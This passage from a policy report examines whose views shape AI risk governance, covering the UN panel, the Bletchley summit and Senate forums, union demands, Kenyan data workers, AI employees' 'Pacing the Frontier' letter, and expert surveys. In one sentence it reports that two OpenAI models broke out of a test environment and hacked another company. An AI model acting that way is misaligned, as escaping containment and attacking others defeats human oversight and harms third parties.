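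The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists five backgrounds: academia, the private sector, civil society, government or international organisations, and the technical community. Workers' organisations have no category of their own, though a union official could count as civil society. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* mentions public health, child development and human rights alongside machine learning among the members' fields. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist, and Bengio, who now helps to lead both of the main international reviews of the evidence.

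CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies two members who work for large AI developers, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. All members serve in a personal capacity and must declare their interests. Declaring an employer lets other people check for its influence but does not end the member's ties to it.

The UN separates this panel, which supplies evidence, from its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, academics and civil society debate what to do about that evidence. The Dialogue's first full session was planned for Geneva in July 2026. This division suits questions such as how well a model can write malicious code. It works less well when the evidence depends on experience of using AI at work, because people with that experience join only after the panel has decided which evidence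 matters.

### Bletchley and the Senate forums

In late 2023, the British government and the US Senate made opposite choices about whom to invite to discuss AI. At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted ministers, about forty companies and industry bodies, and a similar number of universities and civil society organisations. The published list of participants included groups that criticise AI's present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union.

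Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister. Britain's Trades Union Congress coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

The government said it wanted a small event so that participants could have a focused discussion about the most advanced systems. This reasoning has some merit, because Britain wanted the United States and China to sign the same declaration, and a larger meeting with a longer agenda might have made agreement harder. But keeping the meeting small does not explain who was invited. About forty companies and industry bodies attended, and adding a seat or two for unions would not have made the event much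 harder to manage.

On the day the summit opened, union leaders attended a meeting about AI and work at the US Capitol. It was one of nine AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held with three colleagues between September and December 2023. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first forum, as did Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and leaders of the teachers' and screenwriters' unions. The organisers kept the press and public out to encourage candid discussion. Some senators objected that this gave powerful companies private access to lawmakers. It also made it harder for union members to learn what anyone had said on their behalf.

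### Later summits and a closed framework

The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants, and made the future of work one of its five themes. Its final statement promised a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and mentioned "social dialogue", the usual European term for talks between employers, unions and governments. The statement came closer to what the Bletchley letter had asked for, but Britain did not sign it, and neither did the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

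India, which hosted the next summit in February 2026, was more concerned with which countries have a say. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. These demands concern the position of poorer countries, and a government can make them without consulting its own workers.

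It has become harder to see whom the US government consults on AI risk. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). In early November, officials were still withholding information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little way to check whether the government consulted anyone besides the companies whose models it tests.

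Congress has continued to hold small meetings on AI. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a 2026 roundtable of a House subcommittee with executives of AI firms, academics and people introducing AI at major companies. These guests could tell lawmakers much about what companies plan to do with AI, but less about what employees think of it.

### Does a seat bring influence?

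At the Senate forum on work, the union National Nurses United argued for the precautionary principle, under which employers would have to show that an AI tool is safe before nurses have to use it. The senators' policy roadmap of May 2024 encouraged companies to consult unions and other stakeholders as they develop and deploy AI, which was more than unions got at Bletchley. It also asked committees to consider laws on training. But it did not recommend the rule the nurses wanted or give unions any new power to refuse a tool. It was much more definite about money, proposing that federal spending on non-military AI research rise to at least $32 billion a year.

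The International AI Safety Report can similarly be compared with the views of Nelson, one of its 24 advisers, who has called for a wider definition of AI safety. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, environmental harm and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, though it kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio says the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Nelson's advice is not public, so she may have accepted that reason, but her presence did not keep the wider agenda in the report.

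Advisers' influence is easier to see in state legislatures, because witnesses testify in public and changes to a bill's wording are on record. Jacobson and colleagues followed a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was a racial bias to correct. Jeff Clayton, who represented the bail industry, told legislators that transparency was the most important part, whatever they decided about bias. Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept public access to the software's documentation and data, and passed the bill with support from both parties.

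Clayton got what he asked for, though perhaps only because he limited his request to what opponents could accept. He also had a commercial interest, since the software could replace the cash bail his industry sells. Jacobson and colleagues found that six academics testified for limits on facial recognition in Colorado in 2022. The bill won more Republican votes than a 2021 insurance bill that had no academics speak at its hearings. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they cannot say how often academics testify and lose.

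Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) found in an experiment that narratives about AI persuaded state legislators as much as expert information did. This should help groups with first-hand experience of AI if they are invited to describe it, but it could equally help a company with a moving story about a patient whose life its product saved.

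Some groups have influenced parliaments without a seat on any panel. ControlAI, a British organisation that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted a bill to ban the development of such systems, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. Still, ControlAI got its own wording before Parliament, whereas the unions at the Senate forums relied on four senators to write up what they said.

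## What do workers and unions say about AI risk, and where are they heard?

Researchers who study expert opinion seldom ask workers about AI, but pollsters, unions and courts have heard a good deal from them. The dangers workers see depend on their jobs. An insurance clerk may worry about software that scores her calls or takes over her job. Someone who labels violent images to train a filter may worry about nightmares and low pay. An engineer at an AI company may worry that its next model will escape human control.

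### People who work with AI or under it

In April 2024, YouGov surveyed 1,451 working adults for the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions. Of these, 69% thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI. Opposition to using AI in decisions about staff rose with the stakes, from 71% for performance management and bonuses to 77% for hiring and 86% for firing. The sample was not limited to union members, but the TUC commissioned the poll. The published results also do not show how many people would still want consultation if it delayed a useful tool.

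In another poll for the TUC, 51% of the public feared that AI and other new technologies could threaten their job or worsen its terms, according to HRreview's *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds*. Labour, Conservative and Reform voters were about equally concerned. The think tank IPPR (2026) found that one in five workers said AI was making their job worse, and one in 25 said they had already lost their job to it. Far more people fear harm than report experiencing it, which could be because AI is still spreading through workplaces or because the fear is exaggerated.

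The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), written for a parliamentary committee, cites an Oxford study of Uber drivers, whose hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19 after the company introduced algorithmic pricing in 2023. It also describes social workers who save time with AI transcription but remain legally responsible if the software adds false information to a case record.

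The TUC objects to what Uber chose to do with its algorithm. A safety researcher who only checks whether a system does what its developer intended might find nothing wrong with the algorithm.

The submission is weaker on whether AI is useful. It argues that the promised productivity gains have yet to appear, citing an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. But that experiment tested tools from early 2025, and newer models can do far more.

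The TUC, a union federation, is less alarmed about mass unemployment than Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company. It considers a "rapid collapse" in employment unlikely, while Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment up to 20%, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recalls in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. The TUC cites research from King's College London, which found that firms highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average, almost entirely in junior posts. Average pay at these firms rose by more than £1,300, though losing the lowest-paid staff would itself raise the average.

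*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, covers a broader range of dangers, including software that alerts managers when someone says the word "union", algorithms that push people to work at an unsafe pace, discrimination in hiring, and deepfakes that undermine elections. When the federation published the document's eight principles, its Californian leader Lorena Gonzalez called unregulated AI an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity, according to an AFL-CIO press release. None of the principles concerns extinction or systems that escape control, so Gonzalez was probably using "existential threat" more loosely than safety researchers do.

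### What the federations demand

Notice, consultation and bargaining give workers different amounts of power. An employer required to give notice only has to tell staff what is coming. One required to consult also has to hear their objections, but can still go ahead. One required to bargain has to negotiate terms with a union that can refuse to sign and may be able to strike.

The AFL-CIO, which represents nearly 15 million workers, wants employers to negotiate before they adopt AI. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), passed at its June convention, extends this demand to the development of workplace AI and to the public sector. The federation also wants people to review automated decisions and workers to have the right to appeal them. Review alone may achieve little, because a manager with hundreds of automated decisions to check might approve them all. The AFL-CIO therefore also calls for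 a right for workers to override AI systems without retaliation, especially where lives are at stake.

The TUC published a draft law in 2024. Lawyers wrote it with advice from a committee that included unions, academics, members of Parliament and the industry body techUK, although the policy is the TUC's own. The draft covers "high-risk" decisions, those with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a dismissal. Before using AI for such a decision, an employer would have to assess the risks and consult the unions. It would also have to record the system in a published register and review it every 12 months. The draft would make discrimination by AI easier to prove, but would give a new defence to employers that had properly audited their systems.

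The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) wants each employer to reach an "AI Implementation Agreement" with its workforce. According to ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025), an agreement would have to include guarantees on job security, retraining, transparency and privacy.

| Demand | AFL-CIO | TUC | ACTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and consultation | Advance notice of cuts to jobs or job functions | Consultation with unions before high-risk use, repeated every 12 months | Consultation before new AI enters a workplace |
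| Surveillance and data | Disclosure of what employers collect, with opt-in consent | Union access to members' data; no emotion recognition that harms workers | Privacy and data protections in every agreement |
| Bargaining | Negotiation over development and deployment | Extension of statutory collective bargaining to AI | Compulsory AI Implementation Agreements |
| Human review | Review, appeal and a right to override | A personal explanation and human review of high-risk decisions | – |
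| Enforcement | Legal liability, significant fines and protection for whistleblowers | Claims at employment tribunals | A national AI authority; no government funding or contracts without an agreement |

Australian employers already have a duty to consult if AI is likely to change people's jobs. ACTU's *AI* (2026) explains that this duty begins once the employer has decided to introduce the system, though many union agreements require consultation before the decision. Once an insurer has signed a three-year contract for claims software, for example, its staff can still influence the training and redundancy terms, but they have little influence over the choice of software.

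Employers object that such rules are costly. The Australian Industry Group warned that compulsory agreements could further weaken productivity, according to HRD's *Ai Group critical of union push for AI agreements*. In the United States, Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, citing lift operators as an example. This is a good argument against preserving every job, but it has little force against requiring a person to review dismissals.

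The Australian government set up a forum on AI and employment in April 2026 but ruled out a union veto, as Marin-Guzman (2026) reported. The ACTU's secretary, Sally McManus, replied in July that unions want to veto only the harm technology could cause (ACTU, *Unions welcome PM’s AI intervention*, 2026). In practice this may be hard to separate from a veto on technology, since a union that can block a camera because it reads employees' emotions can veto the camera itself.

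State governments may move faster on surveillance. The Premier of Victoria's *Big Tech Must Stop Spying On Workers At Work* (2026) promises a law that would let employers collect biometric data, such as face scans, only if no less intrusive option exists.

British unions have more access to government than they did in 2023, when no union took part in the Bletchley summit. The TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026) lists seats on a panel on AI in the public sector, a taskforce on women in technology and the Mayor of London's taskforce on AI and jobs. Unions also take part in a new AI and Economics Institute. Judging by their names and remits, these bodies deal with jobs, skills and AI adoption, not the dangers of the most advanced models. The AI bill the governing party promised in its manifesto has not appeared.

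### How a bargaining clause works as a safety measure

The best-known union agreement on AI followed a 148-day strike by the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers. The guild's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios changed what a studio could gain from using AI, without banning it.

Under the contract, text from an AI system does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Without this rule, a studio could have a chatbot draft a script, hire a writer to improve it, and treat her work as a rewrite, which pays less and earns less of the credit. The studio must tell the writer if material it gives her came from AI. It cannot require her to use a program such as ChatGPT, but she may choose to use one if the studio agrees.

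Each part of this arrangement has a counterpart in safety regulation. The duty to disclose makes violations easier to detect, and the pay rule removes a reason to misuse AI. The writer can refuse the tool without breaking her contract. If the studio breaks the rules, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator or the studio's goodwill. The contract lasted less than three years, which gave both sides a fixed date to revise the terms as the technology changed.

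Nurses could use the same design for software that recommends which patients can go home. A contract might require the hospital to disclose the software's error rate, protect nurses who overrule it, and let an arbitrator suspend it after a serious mistake. A nurse who risks dismissal for disagreeing with the software is a poor safeguard, even if hospital policy requires a human to make the final decision.

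Collective bargaining over AI has limits. Few workforces have as much power as the writers, who could stop film and television production for months. A contract binds the employer that signs it, but not the developer of the AI model. The writers' guild also did not settle whether studios may train AI on its members' scripts, and only reserved the right to argue that existing rules forbid it. A union may also give up a safety clause for higher pay if its members prefer that.

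Unions have won other protections through bargaining, including limits on surveillance and safeguards against job losses, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. The AFL-CIO's technology institute is a partner in the series, so this is partly the unions' own account. Contract clauses alone also do not show that harm has fallen.

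### Data centres divide the unions

Building workers have gained from the growth of AI. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports one official's estimate that data centres provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the local building unions in Columbus, Ohio. A branch of the boilermakers' union in Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years but is now training more than 200. The national federation of building unions had a record number of members in 2025.

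These unions have lobbied against a proposed moratorium on data centres in Maine, stricter standards in Illinois and the end of a tax exemption in Virginia. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, told Levy the data centres would still get built if his union refused the work. He also said its members work on more than 90% of American data-centre projects, which suggests a refusal could at least delay many of them. But a project counts towards the 90% even if only a few of its workers belong to the union. An industry association estimates that only about a third of data-centre labour is unionised, so contractors might find replacements.

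Other unions see data centres as a threat. Mills Rodrigo describes a public argument in 2026 in which an official from an electricians' branch near Washington urged the public to support data centres. The president of an office workers' union answered that labour should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. The public-sector union AFSCME has raised concerns about the centres' water use (AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026)).

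The disagreement goes beyond construction. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reports that the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human safety operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. Companies reply that human drivers cause too many deaths to justify keeping them once the technology is safer. The American Federation of Teachers, meanwhile, is partnering with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI.

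The AFL-CIO's members are divided over AI. In a June resolution, the federation demanded bargaining over AI but also asked for data centres that union members build, operate and maintain. Leaders at the convention made clear that they did not support a moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Arthur Wheaton, who studies labour at Cornell University, told Axios, "There is no single voice for labor." A researcher surveying union members about AI would therefore get different answers from an electrician, a truck driver and an office worker.

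### Whom do unions speak for?

The AFL-CIO's members are less than a tenth of workers in the United States, and the TUC's 5.3 million members are about a sixth of workers in Britain. The YouGov poll suggests that many non-members also want consultation. Support for the stronger demands is less clear, since only half of the public agreed in the other TUC poll that workers and unions should have an equal say with business about AI.

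Union members and non-members can also have conflicting interests. A firm that stops hiring juniors but keeps all its current staff could satisfy a job-security clause, while graduates who would have applied lose their chance and have no vote on the contract. A union may still defend these graduates, and the TUC does mention the decline in junior jobs, but union members have more reason to insist on their own security.

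Data workers abroad are even further from these debates. They label the examples that AI systems learn from and remove harmful material from online platforms, often for contractors in countries such as Kenya. The TUC wants companies to have a legal duty to check for human rights abuses throughout their global AI supply chains. The AFL-CIO's eight principles do not mention these workers, but its resolution supports foreign aid that raises labour standards in supply chains, partly so that American workers do not have to compete with exploited ones.

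Unions in rich countries can still help other workers be heard. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, a TUC representative was vice-chair of the 2026 committee on platform work. But data workers in Kenya did not elect her, and they have formed their own organisations.

### People who label data and moderate content

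In 2023, about 200 moderators met in Nairobi to form a union, Madung reports in the Nation article *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*. They worked for contractors that served Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT. At the time, 184 Facebook moderators were suing Meta for unfair dismissal. In the same article, Daniel Motaung, who lost his job after trying to organise an earlier union, described hazardous work without hazard pay, very little mental health support and strict non-disclosure agreements.

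Other accounts describe the work itself. Koebler (2026) reports in *A.I. Is African Intelligence* that Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data labeller, spent eight hours a day watching pornography and recording what happened in every frame. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* includes testimony that moderators could lose pay for missing targets even when the material was complex and unclear. Some also feared for their families' safety when the material concerned their own communities.

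For these workers, a safety problem is first a harm to the people who make AI systems safer for everyone else. Their complaints may also matter to users. A moderator who loses pay for working slowly has a reason to guess on difficult cases, and a filter trained on her answers could repeat her mistakes. If a non-disclosure agreement stops her from describing the pressure, the developer's customers are unlikely to find out. The testimony does not show how often this happens, but an audit comparing labels produced under different targets could measure it.

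In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers investigate their own workplaces. They choose their questions and how to present the results, for example as essays, films or comics. Each spends two to four months on the work and is paid for every hour. One group had 19 data workers from countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. Colleagues may tell these workers things they would not tell a visiting academic.

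The Data Workers' Inquiry selects people who already belong to a union, works council, community or campaign group. This probably makes it easier to find people who can speak openly, but it may also leave out those who are content with the work or too frightened to organise. Like the survey of guests at the Summit on Existential Security, the inquiry is better evidence of what concerns a committed group than of how common those concerns are.

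Data workers' demands overlap with those of other unions but start with more basic protections. Kenyan and German workers who met to compare conditions complained of low wages, outsourcing, poor health protection and lack of recognition, according to SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. In June 2026, a coalition of seven African labour organisations called for a binding ILO convention on platform work (HapaKenya, *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit*, 2026).

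### Employees of AI companies

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates this request. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down and were not yet asking any company to do so.

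*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list from that day, with 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. Later reports give higher totals because the list kept growing.

The signatories are a self-selected group, and almost half came from one company, so the list cannot show what share of AI company staff agree. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed alongside engineers, a recruiter and a sales executive, which is unusual for a workers' letter. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter's aim.

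Employees have also opposed company interests more directly. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. In an earlier letter, current and former staff of AI companies said that governments could not rely on these firms to share information about risks voluntarily (Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*). They asked for better protection for whistleblowers. The AFL-CIO also wants this protection for anyone who reports harm from AI at work.

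### Who gets attention?

The July letter quickly drew coverage from Bloomberg, NBC, Reuters, Politico and The Information, according to The AI Daily Brief. Rep. Josh Gottheimer endorsed it a week after publication in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

Data workers have campaigned for years and received press coverage in Kenya and abroad. Tech Edition's *Content moderators around the world join forces to demand better conditions* (2025) reported that moderators had launched a global union alliance in Nairobi that year. But none of the data workers' requests has drawn comparable backing from leading AI companies and a US politician within days.

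Part of the reason may be that people care more about well-paid engineers in California than about moderators in Nairobi, but other explanations also fit. The letter had famous signatories and appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. The signatories warned of a danger to everyone and asked the government to act. Data workers ask AI companies and their contractors to spend more on wages and health care, which the companies have less reason to welcome.

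The letter was a single event, while the data workers' campaign is a long series of smaller ones, so a list of headlines would not compare their coverage fairly. Researchers could count articles in the same newspapers during the week after the letter and the week after the alliance's launch, then compare both with coverage of the military letter, which had many signatories but arose from a different political dispute. Three cases would still not separate the effects of fame, timing, nationality and subject.

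Press attention is also a poor measure of access to lawmaking. The convention that the African organisations wanted was on the ILO's agenda in Geneva, where union representatives negotiate alongside governments and employers. Unlike an open letter, a convention binds the countries that ratify it. But Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute that countries like hers often have no body to make sure companies follow existing laws.

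## Does leaving groups out change which risks and remedies are considered?

Kenyan data labellers, British unions and engineers at AI companies want protection from different things. If few of them take part when experts discuss AI risk, some dangers and remedies may never be considered when people write questionnaires, researchers choose what to study, or governments choose what to regulate. The evidence is strongest for questionnaires, whose design clearly affects which risks rank highest, and weakest for regulation. Whether talk of extinction makes governments neglect other harms is still largely a matter of argument.

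### One worry in a researcher's own words

In their 2024 survey of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked people to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. They sent two reminders and did not pay respondents. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, 81% were men, and a quarter worked in the United States. The responses were more than a year and a half old when the paper appeared in March 2026.

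The table shows 11 of the 51 categories into which the team sorted the answers.

| Category | What the answers were about | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People using AI to do harm on purpose | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers or reducing job opportunities | 7.1% |
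| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |
| Participation | Lack of public involvement in governing AI | 0.1% |

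O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is low partly because of how they sorted the answers. For example, they classified one respondent's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment. The extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey would have included this fear, because they also cover disempowerment that is similarly permanent.

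The shares of answers that mentioned existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment add up to 10.4%. The team could put an answer into as many as three categories, so that total may count some answers more than once. The share that mentioned at least one of the four is between 4.0% and 10.4%. It is probably close to 10.4% if these categories overlap as little as the ones about how people use AI. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them.

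On this wider count, up to three times as many researchers were most worried about advanced AI as the headline suggests. But this count includes milder worries, such as an answer about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests. Even the full 10.4% is less than half the share who worried about how people use AI, so the ranking stays the same, but the "only 3%" figure depends on how the answers are sorted.

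The answers also depended on who responded. Bias was the greatest worry for 8% of women and 4% of men, so if half of the respondents had been women, instead of 18%, about 6% of all respondents would have named it. Beliefs about progress made a larger relative difference. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, compared with 1% of those who did not.

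The researchers also ticked harms on a list taken from a survey of the British public. They most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, as the public had. When they answered in their own words, only 4.0% of answers were about privacy and 1.1% about training data. A list reminds people of harms they consider real but would not have thought to mention, so whoever writes it has some influence over the result.

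### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

This survey counts how many researchers name extinction as their greatest worry, so it does not contradict the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher saw a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of a damaging wave of fake news at 95%. They might all name fake news as their greatest worry, so nobody would name extinction, but the median probability of extinction would be 5%. If instead three researchers were certain of extinction and the other 97 ruled it out, 3% would name it as their greatest worry, but the median probability would be zero.

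Evidence from a single group of people suggests the same thing. Grace and colleagues, whose survey produced the median of 5%, also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% chose one of those levels for worsening economic inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh in the paper's ranking.

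The paper acknowledges that "concern" is an ambiguous measure, since a scenario may worry people because it seems likely or because it would be disastrous. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking about likelihood and impact separately. They found that experts see existential risks as less likely but more damaging, which would explain why few people name extinction first even though many take it seriously.

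Experts' estimates also depend heavily on the size of the harm in the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. A newspaper could use the same panel to report that AI disaster is likely or that it is very unlikely, depending on which question it cited.

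Both questions are also better suited to sudden harms than gradual ones. Experts mostly expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Hiring software that unfairly rejects a million people over ten years might do as much damage, but few forecasters would call it an event. A labour lawyer on the team writing the questions might have pointed this out, but so might a machine-learning researcher, so the lack of a lawyer may not explain the omission.

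### The quarrel over AI Impacts' wording

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would happen. He also thought such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

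The questionnaire was less one-sided than van Erven's complaint suggests. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Grace also argues in the FAQ that people often assumed nobody working in AI feared extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this.

Van Erven's point about mechanisms is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the version about AI advances in general and 10% for the version only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. A single route to extinction can't be more likely than all the routes together, so the result suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate before being asked. But vagueness had not inflated the answers,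 since naming a mechanism raised them.

Wording made an even larger difference to the forecasts of automation. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same. People who answered about occupations had first considered several jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how much the work involves. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but it is much larger than most differences between groups of experts.

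Grace, in turn, criticises the University College London survey for its 4% response rate, for reporting no efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and for excluding about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. These are fair criticisms of the survey's percentages, but they do not settle the disagreement about which questions to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, and a higher response rate would not resolve that objection. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the AI Impacts survey, would rather fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

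### What safety papers leave out

A research field that overlooks a harm may lack the tests or data to deal with it later, whereas a narrow questionnaire is easy to replace. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, examined the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified 2,182 as AI safety papers and 4,226 as AI ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

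Some of the 89% of safety papers coded as not mentioning harm to people may still be about protecting people. The coding rules did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone, or of generic "harmful content", as harm to people. A paper about stopping a model from helping terrorists cause a pandemic could therefore have been coded as not mentioning such harm.

Part of the result also follows from how Silva defined safety. Silva limited it to problems such as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and usually classed research on social bias in language models as ethics. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities, but a paper mainly about racial bias would seldom have counted as a safety paper. The number of safety papers that mention race depends on the labels, because the labels decide which papers count as safety papers. Silva acknowledges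 the problem with the definition but presents this number as independent of the labels.

Two other measures are more convincing. Of the 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in the language of safety. The rest included studies of toxic-language filters, which researchers had found to harm speakers of African American English. A safety team that tests only whether its filter blocks abuse would miss this problem, but people whose harmless messages the filter removes would probably notice it.

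The safety and ethics papers also used different methods. Nearly 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and only about 1% used studies of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Some problems are hard to detect with a benchmark, such as a nurse no longer checking a program's advice or a moderator being unable to sleep.

The same data do not support the claim that work on catastrophe has pushed out work on present harms. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Such work may help prevent a catastrophe, but it may also help with ordinary faults. From 2020 to 2025, safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, while ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total. At the machine-learning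 and language conferences alone, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%.

Silva's study also does not record who wrote the papers, so we cannot tell from it whether having more Black researchers or social scientists in AI safety would have changed the topics. There is some reason to expect an effect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Western discussions of fairness often focus on race and gender, while in India caste, religion and 22 official languages also matter. A designer who has never encountered caste might test an Indian hiring program for gender bias, find none and approve it without checking for caste bias. This example shows how leaving out a group could change which risks researchers consider, but not how often that happens.

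### What companies test and report

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the test results at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. According to Silva, these frameworks focus on loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most set no such threshold for discrimination, such as a large gap in performance between racial groups. Silva names two exceptions, which show that companies can include discrimination if they choose to. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

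A company without such a trigger may still test for bias under another policy, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' public reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial. The study checked 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously than developers did.

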